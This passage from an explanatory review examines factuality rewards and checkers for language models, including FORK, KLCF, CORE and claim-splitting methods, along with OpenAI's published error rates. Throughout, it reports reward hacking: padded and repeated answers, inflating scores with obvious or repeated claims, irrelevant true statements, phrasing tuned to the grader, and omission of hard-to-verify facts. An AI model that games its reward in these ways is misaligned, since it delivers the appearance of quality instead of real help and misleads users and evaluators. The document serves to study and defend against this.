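Ryu and colleagues did this with the same model and the same collection of questions. They first tried repairing the rubrics. One version added two general criteria to every rubric, that each part of the answer be necessary and that each claim be correct. Another raised the weights of the absence criteria. The models trained on these two versions still wrote answers of well over 8,000 characters, and a judge preferred those answers to the original model's less than 10% of the time. The general criteria probably failed because they are all-or-nothing. Once an answer contains one unnecessary sentence or one false claim, adding more doesn't lower the reward.

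*RubricArmor* (2026) describes two other approaches, repairing faulty rubrics before training and randomly dropping some criteria at each training step. Dropping criteria makes it harder for a model to exploit any one rubric, but it doesn't add a penalty for unnecessary text.

Ryu and colleagues' own reward, FORK, charges for every sentence that doesn't contribute. It works as follows.

1. **Split the answer into units.** A unit is roughly a sentence. Greetings, headings and transitions don't count.
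2. **Share out the credit.** For each criterion that the answer meets, the grader finds the units that help to meet it. Each such criterion has one point of credit, which those units share equally.
3. **Decide which units are necessary.** The grader sets a cut-off for the answer, and units with less credit than that are unnecessary. The cut-off varies because a criterion that calls for four medicines may reasonably spread its credit over four sentences.
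4. **Check each unit for errors.** One false claim makes the whole unit incorrect.
5. **Combine the results.** Precision is the share of units that are both necessary and correct. Recall is the ordinary rubric reward. FORK combines them in an Fβ score:

reward = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

When β is 1, this is the harmonic mean, and a higher β gives more weight to recall.

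Suppose a user asks whether allergies can cause a cough and what helps. A hypothetical rubric gives a weight of 4 to saying that allergies can cause coughing, and 2 each to explaining that mucus drips down the throat, naming a suitable medicine and saying when to see a doctor. The answer has four sentences, and the grader sets the cut-off at 0.75.

| Sentence | Criteria | Credit | Necessary | Correct |
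|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies can cause a cough because mucus drips down the throat. | coughing, mucus | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | yes | yes |
| An antihistamine can help by killing the pollen. | medicine | 1 | yes | no |
| Mucus running down the throat makes people cough. | mucus | 0.5 | no | yes |
| Dogs can have allergies too. | none | 0 | no | yes |

The answer meets criteria worth 8 of the 10 points, so the ordinary rubric reward is .80. Only the first sentence is both necessary and correct, so precision is .25 and the FORK reward, with β = 1, is .38. Deleting the last two sentences and correcting the one about antihistamines would leave the ordinary reward at .80 but raise FORK's to .89. Adding a correct sentence about when to see a doctor would then raise both rewards to 1.

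FORK still allows a good deal of guessing. With β = 1, an answer gets a reward of .419 if 10 of its 20 sentences are necessary and correct and its recall is 36%, which is close to what models trained with FORK achieve. Adding a correct sentence that meets a criterion worth 4% of the weight would raise the reward to about .454, while adding a useless one would lower it to .410. The added sentence therefore needs only about a 20% chance of succeeding to raise the expected reward. A sentence that met the criterion but contained an error would still raise the reward to about .435, because recall would go up and the only penalty for the error is that the sentence wouldn't count as necessary and correct when precision is calculated.

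### What the FORK experiments found

The table shows results on the RubricHub medical test questions, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. The last column is the win rate on HealthBench.

| Training | Recall | Precision | Characters | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – | – |
| Ordinary rubric reward | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% | 7.1% |
| New criteria added during training | 38.7% | 26.8% | 8,736 | 10.6% | 22.1% |
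| Two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% | 18.5% |
| Grader's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 3,584 | 65.4% | 71.6% |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% | 74.1% |

Ryu and colleagues report that FORK had a win rate of 68.0% on RubricHub and 74.1% on HealthBench, compared with 10.6% and 22.1% for the best competing rubric method, which adds new criteria during training. FORK's improvement over the ordinary reward was even larger. Its answers were 2.6 times shorter than those from the ordinary reward, but they covered three points less of the rubric. With β = 1.25, recall was the same as with the ordinary reward (35.8%), and the answers were 2.1 times shorter.

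Most of what FORK removed seems to have been padding. If sentences are of similar length, multiplying an answer's length by its precision estimates how much of its text is necessary and correct. The average answer from the model trained with the ordinary reward has about 2,300 characters of necessary and correct text and 6,900 characters of other text. With FORK at β = 1, it has about 1,900 characters of necessary and correct text and 1,700 of other text.

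In one example of the padding, the model trained with the ordinary reward gave a complete answer to a question about allergies and coughing and signed it "Stay well! Qwen". It then answered the question again, signed off again and continued in the same way. Training limited each answer to 2,000 tokens (word fragments), and many of the model's answers were probably close to that limit. In a mathematics example, the model correctly calculated that the work done by a force was 2π, then added a "verification" step that contradicted this.

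FORK improved coverage with almost no increase in errors. GPT-5.4 rated its factual correctness at 4.81, slightly below the original model's 4.90 and well above the 3.77 of the model trained with the ordinary reward. A simpler reward, in which the grader just chooses the better answer overall, gave nearly the same win rate, so FORK's main advantage over it is higher recall.

The loss of coverage was larger in science. On ResearchQA, a separate test, the ordinary reward raised recall from 48.3% to 64.4%, while FORK raised it to 58.9%, a gain about a third smaller. FORK's win rate was 67.1%, against 16.1% for the ordinary reward.

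Language models did all the grading, and they are less reliable at judging necessity than correctness. Before training, Ryu and colleagues compared possible graders with the majority view of three leading models on 40 answers. The chosen grader's judgments correlated with that majority at .70 on whether a sentence was correct, but only .53 on whether it was necessary. This is why they introduced shared credit. In a version of FORK where the grader judged necessity directly, the win rate was 44.0%.

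They also tested shared credit by deleting sentences from answers, starting with those it marked as unnecessary. Recall hardly fell until 40% of the sentences were gone. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because recall and shared credit depend on the same rubric, so deleting a sentence that earns no credit usually doesn't lower recall. If the rubric omits something a patient needs to know, FORK marks a sentence about it as unnecessary. The correctness check is also limited because the grader relies on its existing knowledge and doesn't search for evidence.

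### Asking only for what the model knows

A rubric can also include facts that the model has never learned, which it can get credit for only by guessing. Lin and colleagues' pilot study suggested that training on unfamiliar facts can teach a model to make unsupported claims. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* introduces KLCF, a method that tries to avoid this by building the rubric from the starting model's own answers.

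Before the main training, the starting model answers each question, a second model extracts the claims, and a third checks them against Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and minor details, become the checklist, with about 11 facts per question for the 14B model. Training then uses two rewards.

The **checklist reward** counts how many of these facts the new answer states correctly, contradicts or omits. Recall is the share of all listed facts that it states correctly, and precision is the share among only those it states or contradicts. The **truthfulness reward** covers every claim in the answer, whether or not it is on the list. A small model, trained on supported and refuted claims, estimates the probability that each claim is true, and the reward is the average. The version with the best balance weights them as follows:

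reward = ¼ × checklist recall + ¼ × checklist precision + ½ × average probability of truth

A small extra term rewards general quality, and very long answers lose up to a full point. An answer that states 6 of 11 facts correctly, contradicts one and omits four has a recall of .55 and a precision of .86. If its claims have an average probability of .70 of being true, its total score is also about .70.

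The table shows how each reward affected Qwen2.5-14B. Each cell gives recall, precision and win rate. Recall is defined as in F1@K, with *K* = 64, and GPT-4.1 was the judge for the win rate.

| Reward | LongFact | Factory-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4%, 68.5%, – | 23.9%, 31.4%, – |
| Checklist only | 72.9%, 67.2%, 95.0% | 24.3%, 26.6%, 81.5% |
| Both | 77.6%, 70.4%, 94.6% | 29.6%, 35.0%, 65.5% |
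| Truthfulness only | 63.3%, 79.3%, 36.8% | 24.3%, 49.2%, 15.3% |

The checklist alone lowered precision on both tests, even though every fact on it came from the model itself. Using the two rewards together improved both recall and precision. The paper says the truthfulness reward alone severely reduces recall. That happened on a third test, LongWiki, where recall fell from 66.1% to 36.9%, but not on the two tests in the table.

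Which version is best depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Judging from the averages on LongFact, answers contained about 50 supported and 21 unsupported claims with both rewards, against 41 and 11 with truthfulness alone. If a supported claim earns one point, the extra claims raise the score only when the penalty for an unsupported claim is below about 0.9 points. The results were clearer for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a version already trained to follow instructions. By the same rough calculation, KLCF raised its supported claims from about 26 to 44 and its unsupported ones from 7 to 10, which improves the score at any penalty below about five points.

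It's less clear how much of this is due to the checklist. For a third model, the paper compares KLCF with a simpler reward that combines FActScore with the number of claims. On LongFact, KLCF had a recall of 66.8% and a precision of 78.3%, compared with 65.2% and 75.7% for the simpler reward. On Factory-Hard, the simpler reward had a slightly higher F1@K. KLCF has a clearer advantage in speed, since it needs no searches during training and scores an answer in about two seconds instead of eleven.

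Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct checked claims against the same copy of Wikipedia both to prepare the training data and in most of the tests, so KLCF may have partly learned what that model tends to accept. A few of the published figures also don't fit the paper's definitions. For one model on LongWiki, recall and precision are both .548 but F1 is .578, although F1, as an average of harmonic means, can't be higher than both.

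KLCF can't teach a model new facts, a limit the paper describes as deliberate. Its checklist also can't include facts that the starting model learned but left out when it answered the question. If the model learned little about a subject, the checklist will be short, and an answer could cover all of it and still leave out what the reader wanted to know.

### Do judges prefer longer answers?

The KLCF results suggest that some model judges prefer answers with more unsupported claims. GPT-4.1 was told to consider both factuality and comprehensiveness when judging answers. On Factory-Hard, the model trained only on the checklist made about as many supported claims as the original and roughly nine more unsupported ones, but GPT-4.1 preferred its answers 81.5% of the time. The model trained only on truthfulness had by far the highest precision, but GPT-4.1 preferred its answers only 15.3% of the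 time.

The judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' study had different instructions and usually preferred the shorter answers. They had to count false claims and score an answer that listed many items with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. Ryu and colleagues used the same prompt for their main results, then tried another. With the second prompt, the win rate of one FORK variant, whose answers averaged 6,748 characters, rose from 20.7% to 88.6%, and that of standard FORK with β = 1 rose from 68.0% to 84.8%. They didn't report the second prompt's results for the ordinary rubric reward, so that reward's 3.1% win rate might also have depended on the instructions.

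More detail doesn't always win over a model judge, either, as the Meta reward with a heavy detail weight showed.

None of these studies asked people to choose between the long and short answers. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their model checkers agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts usually agree with one another. But the experts were judging whether an answer met a criterion, so their judgments don't show which answer they would rather read.

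## How accurate are the counts, and can a model inflate them?

GPT-4 wrote that Alfred Hitchcock died on April 29, 1980, in Bel-Air, California, and left a rich legacy of suspenseful and thrilling films that still captivate and inspire audiences and filmmakers. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, split this sentence by hand into 15 claims, with separate claims for the day, the month and the year. Their automatic method produced eight claims and kept the date whole. Both splits are defensible, but they give different scores if the sentence contains one error.

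| Error in the sentence | Precision with 15 claims | Precision with 8 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong year | 14/15 = 93% | 7/8 = 88% |
| Wrong day, month and year | 12/15 = 80% | 7/8 = 88% |

The finer split gives the higher score for the small error and the lower score for the large one.

### Splitting the same biographies in different ways

Wanner and colleagues measured this effect on biographies that Min and colleagues had collected, 500 from each of 12 models. They changed only the splitting method. For four of the methods, the table shows averages over all 12 models, followed by the scores of two individual models.

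| Splitting method | Claims per biography | FActScore | Alpaca 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE prompt | 20.2 | 33.0% | 33.7% | 34.0% |
| FActScore prompt | 32.6 | 35.3% | 36.9% | 35.2% |
| Wanner and colleagues' prompt | 43.5 | 33.0% | 35.0% | 32.4% |
| Grammar-based program | 33.2 | 24.1% | 27.4% | 21.7% |

The scores in the last row are low because the program split sentences badly. For example, it turned "civil rights" into the claim "Rights are civil", and only 86% of its claims matched the meaning of the original sentence. The three prompts give similar scores, although whether Alpaca or Vicuna scores higher depends on the prompt.

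The number of claims more than doubles between the first and third rows while precision stays at 33%. This changes any score that depends on the count. With *K* = 20, for example, the averages give an F1@K of about .33 for the WiCE prompt and .45 for Wanner and colleagues' prompt. When *K* is fixed, finer splitting favours shorter answers, because a model needs less text to reach *K*. Setting *K* from answers split by the same method removes much of the problem, but evaluators do this differently. Song and colleagues use the median number of extracted claims, and Luo and colleagues use the median number of supported claims.

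In a one-off comparison, every model's answers go through the same splitter, so most of its effect on the counts cancels out. Using the counts as a training reward could instead favor phrasing that suits the splitter. A model could learn to put details that are likely to be correct into long strings of adjectives, each of which becomes a claim, and doubtful details into phrases that stay whole. Wanner and colleagues didn't train a model, so they didn't test this possibility.

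They recommend checking each claim against the sentence it came from and discarding it if that sentence doesn't support it. With the FActScore prompt, this raised ChatGPT's score from 52.2% to 59.9%, probably in part because the data include refusals, which contain no biographical claims to extract. The extra check took 250 GPU hours, compared with 450 for the scoring itself.

### Which statements count as claims?

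FActScore and SAFE would extract the claim that Hitchcock's legacy is "rich", although no source can settle it. Song and colleagues found claims such as "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number" in SAFE's lists. Their own method, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with the details needed to identify it, such as the time and place. It excludes advice, opinions and fiction.

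Three annotators compared the claim lists from SAFE and VeriScore for 120 texts and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. The comparison was somewhat unfair to SAFE, because Song and colleagues left out its relevance check to save time and money. VeriScore distinguished well between kinds of text, finding about two claims per sentence in GPT-4's biographies and almost none in its short stories.

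The restriction helps answers that explain or advise, which are often longer, because their opinions no longer count as unsupported claims. If it were used in a reward, a model could also replace a doubtful fact with an opinion without penalty.

With OpenAI's models, VeriScore cost $1,038 for 400 answers, or about $2.60 each. This is not far below the $4 Min and colleagues paid for human checking. Song and colleagues therefore trained small open models to do the same work. On a single graphics card, these took about four hours to extract the claims from 400 answers.

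### Claims that lose their context

FActScore extracted the claim "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. A checker given only this claim can't determine whose credits to look up. VeriScore avoids this problem by giving the extracting model up to three sentences before the one it is splitting and one after it.

However, *DnDScore* (2024) reports that adding context to each sentence before splitting it into claims produced duplicates that stated the same background fact. Removing duplicates then lowered FActScore by almost four percent, compared with no more than two percent for the other methods.

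Splitting a sentence into separate claims can lose the connection between them. Song and colleagues cite a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. A checker can confirm the victory and the reputation separately without checking whether one led to the other. VeriScore keeps such sentences whole, but then often finds no source that covers the entire statement. Its claims from explanatory answers average 12 words, compared with 7 for FActScore's claims from biographies.

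Splitting sentences that explain causes into separate claims favours explanations with correct facts but faulty reasoning, while keeping them whole favours lists of simple facts. A model rewarded under the first method would have no reason to get causes right, and under the second it could learn to leave them out.

### Repeated and obvious claims

An answer that said "Biden is a human" in ten different ways would get perfect precision, because every claim is correct. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) developed CORE, a method that removes obvious or repeated claims before scoring. They also tested whether models could learn to raise their scores with such claims. They wrote a few example biographies made of them, had a model produce many more in the same style, and trained two small models on these biographies, Mistral 7B and OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. They then gave both models an ordinary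 request for a biography.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, obvious statements | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, repeated statements | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious statements | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated statements | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 has little information about most people, but it scored 28 points higher by stating the obvious than Mistral did with real biographies. Repetition raised its score less, presumably because repeating a statement only helps if the statement is true.

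Jiang and colleagues also damaged ordinary biographies by giving each supported claim a 50% chance of becoming false. Adding enough obvious or repeated sentences raised the damaged versions' FActScore above the originals'. With CORE, the damaged versions never scored higher than the originals.

CORE works between splitting and checking:

1. **Compare the claims with each other.** If one claim implies another, CORE can keep only one of them. "He was a pilot" and "he was the command module pilot for Apollo 11" can't both count.
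2. **Measure how informative each claim is.** The evaluator lists statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists" or "this person is famous". A small model estimates the probability of each claim given those statements, and the claim's weight is the negative logarithm of that probability. With natural logarithms, a claim with a probability of 90% has a weight of 0.1, and one with a probability of 1% has a weight of 4.6.
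3. **Choose the best set.** An algorithm finds the compatible claims with the highest total weight. It also requires a minimum share of them to match the sentences they came from.
4. **Check only these claims.** The score is the share of them that the evidence supports.

The weights also stop a model from gaining credit by asserting every possibility. If an answer says that a coin landed both heads and tails, ordinary splitting can produce one true claim and one false one, for a precision of 50%. CORE keeps the combined claim and gives it a score of zero because it is impossible.

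Repeated and obvious claims favour long answers, and they matter far more when the score is a training reward than in a one-off test. CORE lowered the score of Mistral's ordinary biographies by only about four points, so those biographies contained few such claims. Biographies made deliberately obvious and repetitive had gained 24 to 29 points. Jiang and colleagues taught the models this style with examples, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would discover it through reinforcement learning. But models rewarded for precision did learn to add true, irrelevant statements.

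CORE alone wouldn't filter out facts about immigration law, because they are neither repetitive nor obvious from the statement that Leon Wildes was a person. Jiang and colleagues therefore allow an extra step in which a language model gives irrelevant claims a weight of zero.

CORE needs only modest computing power because small models do the comparisons, but the number of comparisons grows quickly, from 870 ordered pairs for an answer with 30 claims to 3,540 for one with 60. CORE can also remove material that belongs in an answer. It lowered Mistral's score for ordinary medical answers from 83.4% to 71.3%, perhaps because general statements are often useful in medicine. Jiang and colleagues warn that CORE can't stop every way of inflating a score, and they didn't use it as a reward.

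### Missing and conflicting evidence

Most unsupported claims fail because the checker finds too little evidence. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with Google search results. These people judged 55% of the claims supported and 2.8% contradicted. For 40%, the results didn't cover some part of the claim, and for 2.2%, the results conflicted with each other. One claim without enough evidence was that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. The search results didn't mention stuffed tigers and the Meiji era together.

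The score therefore depends heavily on which source the checker uses, as the low biography scores in Jafari and colleagues' recall study suggested. When Marinescu and colleagues checked the same answers to history questions against two sources, one version of their method gave a precision of .45 with Wikipedia and .76 with Google. *MedScore* (2025) also reports that the choice of verification method greatly changes the scores of medical answers.

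FactReasoner, a method by Marinescu and colleagues, weighs all the evidence about a claim together. It starts each claim at a 50% chance of being true and assumes each retrieved passage is 99% reliable. A language model estimates how strongly each passage supports or contradicts the claim. Suppose one passage supports it with a probability of .8 and another contradicts it with a probability of .9. The weight for "true" is .8 × .1 = .08 and the weight for "false" is .2 × .9 = .18, so the claim has about a 31% chance of being true (.08 ÷ .26). Allowing for the 1% chance that a passage is wrong raises this to 32%. If a third passage contradicts the second, the probability rises to 59%, and the claim counts as supported.

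The test used the 157 ChatGPT biographies that people had checked by hand, for which the correct average precision is .62. Llama 3.1 70B made the judgements. The last column is a rough upper limit, based on the paper's formulas, for a biography with 31 claims and three passages retrieved for each claim.

| Method | Measured precision | F1 against human labels | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore prompt | .59 | .73 | 31 |
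| VeriScore prompt | .38 | .64 | 31 |
| FactReasoner, each claim with its own passages | .42 | .71 | 93 |
| FactReasoner, each claim with all passages | .60 | .83 | 2,883 |
| FactReasoner, passages also compared with each other | .60 | .83 | 11,532 |

FActScore's average over many answers is nearly right because its errors mostly cancel out. Judging by its F1 score, it wrongly accepted about five claims per biography and wrongly rejected about six. If the score is used as a reward, random errors add noise, but a model can learn to exploit errors that follow a pattern.

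FactReasoner's improvement came from comparing every claim with every passage, so evidence found for one claim could help settle another. Resolving conflicts between passages added almost nothing, since most of the related passages agreed. It might matter more for politics or disputed history. FactReasoner and the simpler methods gave similar scores to answers without human labels, and we can't tell from those scores which method was more accurate.

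Missing evidence favours short answers made up of well-documented facts. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues show how this encourages omission. Their system corrects an answer using FactReasoner's verdicts and tells the model to remove claims FactReasoner couldn't verify. In their example, precision rises from .42 to .93, but part of the gain comes from deleting a claim that may have been true. FactReasoner also scored the corrected answer, even though its verdicts had guided the corrections.

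A reward would have the same effect on a larger scale, training a model to omit true facts that are hard to find online. Searching more widely would reduce this but cost more. Penalizing only contradictions, as Binary RAR does, favours longer answers instead.

### Testing the checkers against experts

Experts also make mistakes, especially with difficult material. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check research reports in their own fields that AI agents had written. Among the sentences, they hid 143 with known answers, including 120 they had altered to contain an error. The specialists judged only 60.8% of these 143 correctly. Since only 23 of the hidden sentences were true, at least 33 of the roughly 56 mistakes were false sentences that the specialists accepted.

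The specialists did better when they reviewed verdicts and reasons from AI checkers. After three such rounds, each with a stronger checker than the last, they judged 90.9% correctly. In the first round, the checker corrected them on 22.4% of the hidden sentences and misled them on 2.8%.

Huang and colleagues used the revised labels to test automatic checkers on 621 claims. Every checker in the table used GPT-4.1. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures, which imply that about 61% of the claims were supported.

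| Checker | Correct verdicts | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted | All claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% | 23% | 32% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | 20% | 33% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | 78% | 91% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | 23% | 63% |

The last column is the factual precision that each checker would report, so the same claims could score anywhere from 32% to 91%. VeriScore and SAFE were right less often than a program that accepted every claim, which would be right 61% of the time. They read short search excerpts and often default to "unsupported" when the excerpts are inconclusive. GPT-Researcher, an agent built for writing research reports, accepts claims based on loosely related text. DeepFact-Eval, Huang and colleagues' own checker, reads whole documents and generates follow-up questions about the details.

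SAFE and GPT-Researcher would have opposite effects on answer length if used as rewards. Suppose a claim earns one point if the checker marks it as supported and loses one point otherwise, and the error rates in the table apply to every claim. Under SAFE, even a claim that is certainly true has only a 41% chance of passing, so a model would score best by writing nothing. Under GPT-Researcher, even a claim that is certainly false has a 78% chance of passing, so adding any claim would raise the expected score. Under DeepFact-Eval, adding a claim would raise the expected score if the claim had more than about a 41% chance of being true, which is fairly close to the intended 50%.

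The test was unusually hard, because Huang and colleagues chose important and risky claims and included the altered sentences. The test may also favour DeepFact-Eval, since the specialists revised their labels after reading its verdicts.

The experts' labels depend on how they treat unclear cases. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) had fact-checking experts label about 300 claims from AI answers about political news, to test a newer checker that uses GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 and can search the web. The experts marked a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicted it, and true if the evidence was ambiguous. Under this rule, a checker that defaults to "unsupported", as SAFE often does, would be less accurate on claims it couldn't settle. Wilde and colleagues chose the claims so that 20% were unsupported, because such claims were much rarer in the full data. A program that always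 answered "true" would be right 80% of the time, so high accuracy wouldn't show that a checker can find errors.

A checker's accuracy also depends on its instructions. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had models compare pairs of long factual answers. Changing the prompt and other settings raised GPT-4o's agreement with the correct labels from 63% to 78%. A checker with access to outside tools agreed with those labels more often than human annotators did. The paper also cites earlier evidence that an answer's assertiveness affects how many errors people notice, so a reward based on their judgements could teach a model to sound confident.

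Better checking is affordable for a test but expensive for training. DeepFact-Eval costs about $1.16 per claim, or $36 for a biography with 31 claims. Using it for one pass through the 4,000 training questions in the Meta experiments would cost more than $800,000, at four answers per question and about 45 claims per answer. Checking related claims in groups of ten lowers the cost to $0.21 per claim, but it also lowers accuracy to 76.3%, and the same pass would still cost about $150,000.

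## What do developers' published figures show?

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published both the error rates and the average number of correct claims per response. With both figures, a reader can work out how much correct detail was lost in lowering each new model's error rate. OpenAI's reports on later models mostly describe only the errors.

### Correct and wrong claims in GPT-5's answers

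The figures come from GPT-5's system card, OpenAI's report on how it tested the model. OpenAI used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and let the models browse the web. It compared gpt-5-thinking, a reasoning model, with its predecessor o3, and the faster gpt-5-main with its predecessor GPT-4o. The first three columns of numbers are OpenAI's, and the last two are calculated from them.

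| Model | Claims that are wrong | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Wrong claims per response | All claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.34 | 7.5 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.12 | 8.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.63 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.01 | 7.8 |

If 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims are wrong, its 7.2 correct claims are the other 95.5%. In general,

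wrong claims = correct claims × error rate ÷ (1 − error rate)

This assumes that OpenAI pooled the claims from all responses before calculating the rate, and that every claim is either correct or incorrect. OpenAI defines the rate as the percentage of factual claims with minor or major errors, which is consistent with pooling but doesn't confirm it. If OpenAI averaged the rates of individual responses, and longer responses had higher rates, the models made more wrong claims than the table shows.

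gpt-5-thinking made about 1.3 fewer claims per response than o3, of which 0.5 were correct and 0.78 wrong. gpt-5-main also made about 1.3 fewer than GPT-4o, but 0.9 of those were correct and only 0.38 wrong. If the penalty for a wrong claim is a fixed multiple of the credit for a correct one, gpt-5-thinking scores higher than o3 when that multiple is above about 0.64 (0.5 ÷ 0.78), while gpt-5-main scores higher than GPT-4o only when it is above about 2.4 (0.9 ÷ 0.38). Because the published numbers are rounded, the first threshold could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8 and the second from 2.1 to 2.6.

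gpt-5-main made fewer wrong claims than GPT-4o mostly because its error rate was lower, and partly because it made fewer claims. If GPT-4o had made 1.3 fewer claims at its usual error rate, it would have made about 0.17 fewer wrong ones, less than half of the actual reduction. For gpt-5-thinking, making fewer claims explains only about a fifth of the reduction.

Which model looks best depends on the scoring rule, as in the earlier example of ten claims. *S* is again the number of correct claims and *N* the number of wrong ones. The F1@K scores are approximate because they are calculated from averages.

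| Rule | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | gpt-5-main | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 95.5% | 87.3% | 90.4% | 87.1% |
| *S* | 7.2 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 6.8 |
| *S* − *N* | 6.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| *S* − 3*N* | 6.2 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| F1@8 | .93 | .92 | .81 | .86 |
| F1@20 | .52 | .53 | .44 | .49 |

GPT-4o scores higher than gpt-5-main under every rule except precision and the three-point penalty. gpt-5-thinking has a clearer advantage over o3, which leads only under the plain count and, very slightly, under F1@20. The F1@20 target of 20 claims suits these responses poorly because they average fewer than nine.

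The comparison changes again if major errors matter most. Per hundred responses, gpt-5-main made about 90 fewer correct claims than GPT-4o, but nine fewer of its responses contained a major error. Someone willing to give up ten correct claims to avoid one response with a major error would therefore still prefer gpt-5-main. Compared with o3, gpt-5-thinking made only about three fewer correct claims for each response with a major error that it avoided.

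The missing claims may also have been padding. If two thirds of the 0.9 correct claims that gpt-5-main left out were useless to the reader, the threshold would fall from 2.4 to about 0.8. The counts can't show how many were useful because they weight every correct claim equally. OpenAI doesn't publish this grader's instructions, so it's unclear whether repeated or irrelevant claims count.

These responses are also much shorter than the biographies in earlier sections, which often contained 30 or more claims. Many ChatGPT conversations need only a few facts, so long answers may involve a different trade-off that the averages don't show.

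### How far to trust the grader

The grader is a language model with web access that extracts the claims and checks them for major and minor errors. To test it, OpenAI had people judge claims it had extracted, and they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI then reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. This is plausible, since the specialists in the DeepFact study also accepted many false sentences when they worked alone.

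If the people checked a random sample of claims, their 75% agreement with the grader is hard to reconcile with the published error rates. The grader marked at most 13% of any model's claims as wrong. Even if the people disagreed with all of those verdicts, the other 12 percentage points of disagreement would have to come from claims that they rejected and the grader accepted, which conflicts with OpenAI's finding. The sample probably contained more doubtful claims than ordinary conversations do. In that case, agreement on ordinary claims may be higher than 75%, but nobody can use the figure to correct the published rates.

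Mistakes that affect all models equally would do little harm to the comparison. If the grader wrongly rejected 3% of every model's true claims, that would account for about two thirds of gpt-5-thinking's error rate and a fifth of o3's, but the gap between them would hardly change. Missed claims are a greater concern. The people judged only the claims that the grader had extracted, so their check doesn't show whether it extracted all of them, and the counts of correct claims depend on that.

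### Error rates for biographies and explanations

OpenAI also tested long answers, using prompts from LongFact and FActScore. The grader, o3, listed the relevant claims in each answer, then checked them in groups of ten with up to three web searches per claim.

OpenAI did publish the grader's instructions for this test, and they address some of the counting problems described earlier. The grader lists a repeated claim only once. If it distorts a claim while extracting it, the claim counts as an error only if the original answer was also wrong. When the tested model has no web access, the grader also ignores statements such as "I'm not finding ...", so the model can admit that it knows nothing about a topic without risking an error.

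OpenAI doesn't explain how claims that the grader marks as "unsure" affect the error rate. If they count toward the total but not as errors, adding a claim that nobody can check would lower a model's error rate.

With browsing, OpenAI's published error rates for the five models it tested ranged from 0.6% to 5.7%. OpenAI says gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer errors than o3, which implies a rate of 1% or less for gpt-5-thinking and about 3% to 6% for o3. Since o3 graded its own answers, the real gap would be larger than reported if o3 favoured them.

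OpenAI did not publish counts of correct claims for this test, so the calculation above can be done for everyday conversations but not for biographies. A model writing a biography has far more room to raise its precision by leaving out claims.

### What later system cards report

| Model | Test | Error figures | Correct claims in long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | ChatGPT conversations | by claim, and by response for major errors | reported |
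| GPT-5 | LongFact and FActScore | by claim | not reported |
| GPT-5.2 | ChatGPT conversations | by claim, and by response for major errors | none mentioned |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | no hallucination test among the baseline safety tests | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | conversations that users had flagged | by response | none mentioned |
| Claude Mythos Preview | short factual questions | by question | none mentioned |

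OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking is about as factual as its predecessors or slightly more so. With browsing, its error rate was below 1% in each of five fields, including law, finance and current events. The text gives no overall rate, but Aigazine, a secondary source, puts it at 0.8%, which is consistent with the results for the five fields.

OpenAI probably changed the prompts, the grader or the way it counts claims in the four months between the 4.5% and 0.8% figures, so only figures from the same card are comparable. In the comparison that includes the 0.8% figure, according to Aigazine, GPT-5 Thinking had an error rate of 1.1%, about a quarter of the figure OpenAI had published for it in August. Yet 7.3% of its responses contained a major error, up from 4.8%. If the model still made 0.34 wrong claims per response, a rate of 1.1% would imply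 about 31 claims per response instead of 7.5.

The size of a reported improvement also depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said that responses with errors were 30% less common with GPT-5.2 Thinking than with GPT-5.1 Thinking. By Aigazine's figures, GPT-5.1 was less accurate than GPT-5. GPT-5.2 had 34% fewer responses with a major error than GPT-5.1 (5.8% against 8.8%), but only 21% fewer than GPT-5.

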